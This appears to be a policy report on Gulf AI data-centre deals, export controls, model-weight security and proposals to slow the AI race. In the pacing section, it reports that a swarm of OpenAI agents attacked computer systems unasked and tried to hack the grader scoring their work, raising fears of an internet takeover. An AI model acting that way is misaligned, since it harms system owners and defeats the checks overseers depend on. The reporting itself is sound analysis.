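G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, builds and runs data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's investors include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, a $385 billion Abu Dhabi state fund.

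MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and G42 helped to found in 2024, has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It was also one of the first four funders of Stargate, OpenAI's American data centre venture. These minority stakes bring a share of the profits and good connections, but no control over the models.

Humain is the Saudi equivalent of G42. The kingdom's $900 billion Public Investment Fund set it up in May 2025, and the state oil company Aramco holds 49 percent, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain invested $3 billion in xAI early in 2026, and that stake became SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought xAI. Humain also has its own Arabic model, Allam, and partnerships with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon's cloud business, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

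Humain also plans to use its money to find customers. Its planned $10 billion venture fund will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026).

### Planned and working capacity

| Project | Planned | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts, starting with the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | Buildings for the first 200 megawatts finished but not yet in service |
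| G42 site in Ajman, UAE | 100 megawatts | Close to delivery |
| Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, over 6 by 2034 | Some AMD systems working since August |

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. In December 2026, G42's data centre company announced that it had finished the first two buildings, which are now being tested, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. They make up 4 percent of the planned campus. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports on the Ajman site.

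Saudi Arabia is not as far along. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the AMD systems are serving customers but doesn't give the systems' size. In October Humain announced another 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Early in the year, all the kingdom's data centres, including ordinary ones, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts.

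In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $373 million is for substations and power lines that could supply a gigawatt, and $293 million is for chips that would use only 25 megawatts. The $293 million may not pay for all the chips. Stargate UAE should cost $30 billion for a gigawatt, including the buildings, and at that rate 25 megawatts would cost $750 million.

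The UAE's plans are large even by the standards of the US–China race. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 and Humain to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 systems each. If each system counts as one chip, G42's allowance would match about 80,000 H100s. The UAE's agreement with Washington reportedly allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Two years of imports at that rate would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. But the UAE could not freely use most of that computing power. Under a draft that Reuters reported in May 2025, G42 would get a fifth of the chips and American companies would get the rest.

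### What each side gives

The bargain began in 2023, when G42 reached an understanding with BIS, the American export licensing agency, that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). G42 removed its Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, took a board seat and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Washington then let Microsoft send chips to a site in the UAE, provided that China, its officials and people under sanctions had no access to the site, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*.

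The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. American officials said in May 2025 that the UAE would build or finance American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. Matching the UAE's five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion at Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, so most of the pledge must be for other things.

The agreement is vague. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is a few paragraphs long. It promises "robust US security standards" without listing any and sets up a working group to monitor progress.

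In return, the UAE gets chips, though the terms keep changing. Since 10 July 2026, the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, have been able to receive advanced chips in the UAE without an American licence. Other buyers there, including state-owned corporations, still need a licence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The Commerce Department also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. Restrictions on Chinese companies still apply to everyone.

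G42 and Core42 lose this exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies by then, though the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets them apply to keep their status. An exemption that may last only nine months is still a weak basis for building a multi-gigawatt campus. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

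Saudi Arabia has no such exemption yet. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". Humain also needs the money, since the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on its funding.

### Who checks compliance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities to stop smuggling. Cloud companies have to check their own customers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power is reserved for big American cloud companies and other approved providers. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies adds checks on who owns each customer. BIS's *Addressing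 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to look for indirect as well as direct Chinese ownership.

The most ambitious check is a live monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build one. It would be harder to fool than an inspector, who can mistake a dummy server for a real one. But it may not exist yet. A State Department statement about a meeting on 26 March described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

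None of these checkers is independent, because both governments want the deal to succeed and the companies earn money from it. Trump may also have a conflict of interest. Shortly before his second inauguration, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million for almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* counts at least ten policy decisions since then that benefited the UAE. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026).

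The Democrats stand to gain politically from this accusation, and no investigation has found wrongdoing. Helberg told Congress that the purchase gained the buyer nothing, because the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. Even so, these ties could bias the administration's judgment of whether the UAE is keeping its promises.

### Model weights in another country

The checks so far concern where the chips are and who uses them, rather than the copying of a model's weights. To serve customers from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, a company must put a complete copy of the model's weights there.

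Storing model weights in a Gulf data centre exposes them to the people who work in the building and to the host state, which controls the power supply, network cables, police and visas. RAND's highest security level allows nobody unsupervised physical access to the weights, and a company would find that hard to guarantee in a building that someone else built and helps to run. In the UAE, the host state and the builder are closely connected, because the man who controls G42 is also the national security adviser.

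Neither the May 2025 framework nor the July 2026 rule covers the storage of model weights. The closest commitment came in July 2025, when the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised a new "Gold Standard" for securing "AI models, chips, data and access" but didn't describe it (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan*). That leaves mainly the American companies to decide which models to keep in the Gulf and how to protect them. Reuters reported in 2024 that Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area of the data centre for chips and weights.

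The UAE has a strong reason not to steal a model, since it would risk losing its supply of chips. But this risk only deters thefts that are likely to be noticed. It also does little to stop an employee from spying for a third country, and a Chinese intelligence officer might find it easier to recruit a technician in Abu Dhabi than one in Texas.

The danger of model theft in the Gulf depends on which models companies run there. If a company serves only released models, a stolen copy would be worth much less within months, once open-weight models had caught up. Training a new model there, or using an unreleased one for research, would be far more dangerous. The published terms of the agreement don't rule out either use.

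### Iranian attacks

Enemies of the host state can also destroy the data centre. After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states where American forces are based. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. At Stargate UAE's average price, the two finished buildings and the equipment to fill them would cost about $6 billion.

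A missile strike on a data center would destroy chips, and the lost computing power might take months or years to replace. The model would survive because the developer has other copies.

The UAE now plans to spread most of the campus across the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials are considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. They also want interceptors and jamming equipment against drones. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the campus makes sense against missiles but makes model weights harder to protect, since every extra site that holds a copy needs its own guards, vetted staff and secure links.

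### Whether the deals help the United States

Supporters think the deals tie the Gulf to American technology for decades. The record so far supports them. G42 gave up Huawei and most of its Chinese business, agreed to let American officials monitor it and is now considering American owners. Washington granted only temporary permission in return for each concession, so it had something to bargain with the next time.

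David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that refusing to sell AI chips to the Gulf states would push them towards China. This argument is less convincing, because Huawei's entire output of AI chips in 2024 was equivalent to about 65,000 H100s, while the UAE may import about 17 times that each year from Nvidia. China could have offered cheap models and some chips, but far fewer chips than Nvidia.

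Critics say that building AI computing power in the Gulf puts a strategic asset within reach of other states. Washington can refuse to send more chips, but it can't easily recover the ones already in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also gains leverage over American companies as they come to depend on computing power there. American ownership of G42 would put the company under American law, but its data centers would still be in the UAE, within range of Iranian attack.

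The two views are compatible while the Gulf sites are small. With 200 megawatts about to enter service, Washington has far more to withhold than the UAE does. The UAE's position would be much stronger at five gigawatts, so the rules on how companies must protect weights there should be settled before the campus grows. The war seems to have pushed policy towards looser rules instead. BIS cited the UAE's help in the campaign against Iran when it loosened the rules in July, four months after Iran showed it could hit data centres in the UAE.

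### Compared with public computing in Europe

Britain spent much less on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. It cost £225 million (about $300 million), which is close to what Humain is borrowing for 25 megawatts of chips and a hundredth of the cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt.

DeepSeek's V3 needed about 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run, which Isambard-AI could supply in three weeks if it did nothing else. But Isambard-AI serves many research projects at once, and it's far too small to run a frontier model for a whole country. The European Union is planning larger facilities. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and in April it raised the number of gigafactories to as many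 as five. Five would together have as many chips as the UAE may import in one year.

The Gulf states spend billions more than Britain, which buys them enough computing power to offer the best American models to every ministry and company, as well as shares in some of the developers. Britain has a computer for its own researchers, under its own law, and doesn't have to sell the operator to an American company to keep the computer supplied.

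## Proposals for managing the race

Governments and companies have so far mostly tried to win the race for frontier AI, or at least to avoid losing it. Some proposals would change the race itself. One would merge America's leading developers into a national project. Another relies on rival states threatening to sabotage each other's AI. In 2026 the heads of the leading American companies began arguing for a slower pace. All three proposals depend on whether states can steal each other's models.

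### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and AI companies to work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He wanted security similar to RAND's SL5, with data centres guarded like military bases.

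His argument was partly about safety. A country with a lead of a year or two has time to stop and fix a dangerous model, which it probably wouldn't have with a lead of only a month or two.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its top recommendation. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. The commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI, and Chinese policy since then has mostly prioritised AI adoption.

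By December 2026 Congress had not created the programme. The Genesis Mission was presented as comparable to the Manhattan Project but had a different goal, and the leading developers are still competing private companies. Aschenbrenner's forecast has two years left. The need for government funding is a weaker reason for such a project than it was in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion today, and the four biggest American technology companies planned to spend that much every two or three weeks in 2026.

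A better reason for a merger is that it would end the race among American companies. They are so close together that none can stop for long without another overtaking it, whereas a single project would only have to watch foreign rivals. But a merger would also concentrate enormous power in the government, and a well-placed spy could reach everything at once.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A national project might also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that China would not sit still while the United States built something that could overpower it. They expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

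1. States use spies and hackers to watch each other's AI projects.
2. A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance secretly sabotages it, for example by getting an insider to spoil a training run.
3. If that fails, the state moves on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles.
4. Since every state expects this response, none makes the bid.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already roughly describes the situation. To make it more stable, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, work towards inspections and be clear about how they would escalate.

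The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because of timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a state must know how close the rival is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) makes this point. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't detect a better algorithm. Faster research makes the problem worse. If AI speeds up a project's research tenfold, and another state takes a month to notice and another month to decide what to do, the project will by then have made 20 months of progress at the old pace.

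In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics by arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information and that a huge project with thousands of staff is hard to hide. The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic support their argument, since a state could probably get at least as far as the friendly hackers did. Knowing when to strike is harder. Full automation of AI research is an obvious threshold, but companies already automate part of it, and there may be no clear moment when the automation becomes complete.

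Sabotage also seems unlikely to achieve much. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether an attack would delay a project for long. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and carried on. Model weights are easier to replace than centrifuges because a developer can keep copies elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks barely slow DeepCent.

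Missiles would do more lasting damage because they destroy chips, but they are far more likely to start a war. Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf during a war that was already under way, so the attack is weak evidence of how Washington would respond to a Chinese strike on data centres in Texas. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised doubts about the theory's stability in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The attacks least likely to start a war are also the easiest for a determined government to withstand.

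Still, rivals will have reasons to sabotage each other even if no one calls the situation MAIM. The idea is useful as a warning to a government planning a dash for dominance, but it is not a reliable way to stop such an attempt.

### The case for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,386 signatures and says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, went further that month and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

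Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the grader scoring their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

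Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now there is plenty to study, and he believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as some bank supervisors have.
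- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. This is partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The laws would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.

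*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The company also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work.

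### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

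They want to measure progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave to each word that actually came next)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct words. A model that gives each correct word a probability of 10 percent has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each 20 percent has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. The measure is simple and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and counts words the same way. But it mostly reflects pre-training. A developer can make a model much better at hacking or research in post-training without improving its perplexity,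 so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss some of the most dangerous progress.

The proposal also leaves out the hardest parts. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### How much time the delays would buy

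Anthropic's training delay does very little on its own to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that a six-week delay in pre-training postpones them by a median of only two to three days. Research continues during the delay, so the company has better methods when training starts. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

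Waiting periods have a larger effect because they keep the newest model out of research. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated this effect separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
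| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A 60-day wait can delay AI progress by more than 60 days because it applies again to each new model. The total delay isn't much longer than that, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement doesn't show that the forecasting model is right. If it is right, Amodei's waiting period would provide about a third of the extra year he hopes for.

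These figures measure only time. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date, because the work might prevent the theft of the weights.

### Objections to slowing down

In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reports that Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, asked why companies need the government's approval to slow down. Some have already slowed down without it. Anthropic delayed its training run, and OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". But a company that slows down for long loses customers and staff to one that doesn't. Agreeing with competitors to slow down could also break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government involved.

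Sacks also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he suggested the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had drawn attention to the dangers, was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises a milder suspicion, that the companies want rules that protect them from new competitors. Mandatory audits would be easier for Anthropic, which had just listed its shares, than for a small start-up. That is a reason to write the rules carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

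Another objection is that slowing AI development would help China. Leavy (2026) makes it in an opinion piece headlined *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and notes that Amodei supports three bills with that aim, including the Chip Security Act.

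Lifland disagrees from the opposite direction. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual agreement. Beijing could see Amodei's plan to pursue talks while keeping export controls as the kind of deal Salib thinks it would reject. Distrust also extends to researchers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects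 AI to match his skills within a year. Liu keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same thing anyway, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it requires little trust between the two countries.

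### How theft uses up a lead

If the United States is six months ahead of China and both countries progress at the same speed, the United States can pause for up to six months without falling behind. If China steals the newest weights just before the pause begins, any pause would put the United States behind.

| American pause | If the weights are safe | If China has stolen the newest weights |
|---|---|---|
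| None | 6 months ahead | Level |
| 3 months | 3 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| 6 months | Level | 6 months behind |

The right-hand column assumes that China can use the stolen model as well as its owner can. If a shortage of chips halved the speed of China's progress, a three-month pause would leave the United States only a month and a half behind. The United States would also regain a lead once it had built a better model, if China didn't steal that one too. Export controls therefore give the United States more room to slow down, but they don't make up for weak security.

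How long American companies can delay without losing their lead depends on how large it actually is. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's delay of two to three days is trivial against a six-month lead, so it can hardly help China much. A 60-day waiting period that applied only to American companies would use up about four of the six months, by Gould and Bostock's estimate.

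Copying reduces the lead even when no weights are stolen. In July, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

Waiting periods also create a security problem. During the wait, the company's best model sits on its servers, and the company has promised not to use it to improve the next one. If China stole the model on the first day of a 60-day wait, it could use the model for research two months before the company did. Anthropic's decision to improve security before training makes more sense in this respect, because there are no new weights to steal while the company does that work.

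Theft would also hurt the other two proposals. A national project would lose the lead that was supposed to justify it, and because it had merged the country's developers, no separate American company would have another model to fall back on. Under MAIM, a successful thief would have less reason to sabotage the project it had copied, but the victim would have a new reason to attack the thief.

### Why secrecy makes agreements harder to check

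Good security makes a slowdown less risky for the country that slows down, but it also makes the slowdown harder for anyone else to confirm. From outside, an SL5 data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or running an old one. This is an even bigger problem for MAIM, which relies on spies getting in. The access they need to watch a project may also let them copy it, as the NSA did with Huawei's source code.

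Embedded evaluators could check whether a company keeps its promises, but they would also give spies more people to target, and strict compartmentalization of information would limit what the evaluators could see. China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, and the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read its training code.

Arms control offers a partial solution. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They checked for banned missiles in large containers leaving the plant, without learning how the factory made the permitted ones. For AI, inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without seeing any model weights. Lifland prefers limiting the computing power companies use for AI research to limiting what their models can do. Limits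 on computing power would also suit this kind of inspection better.

A chip uses similar amounts of power whether it is answering customers' questions or testing a new training method. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need reliable records from the chips, or a way to rerun a sample of the work on machines that both governments trust.
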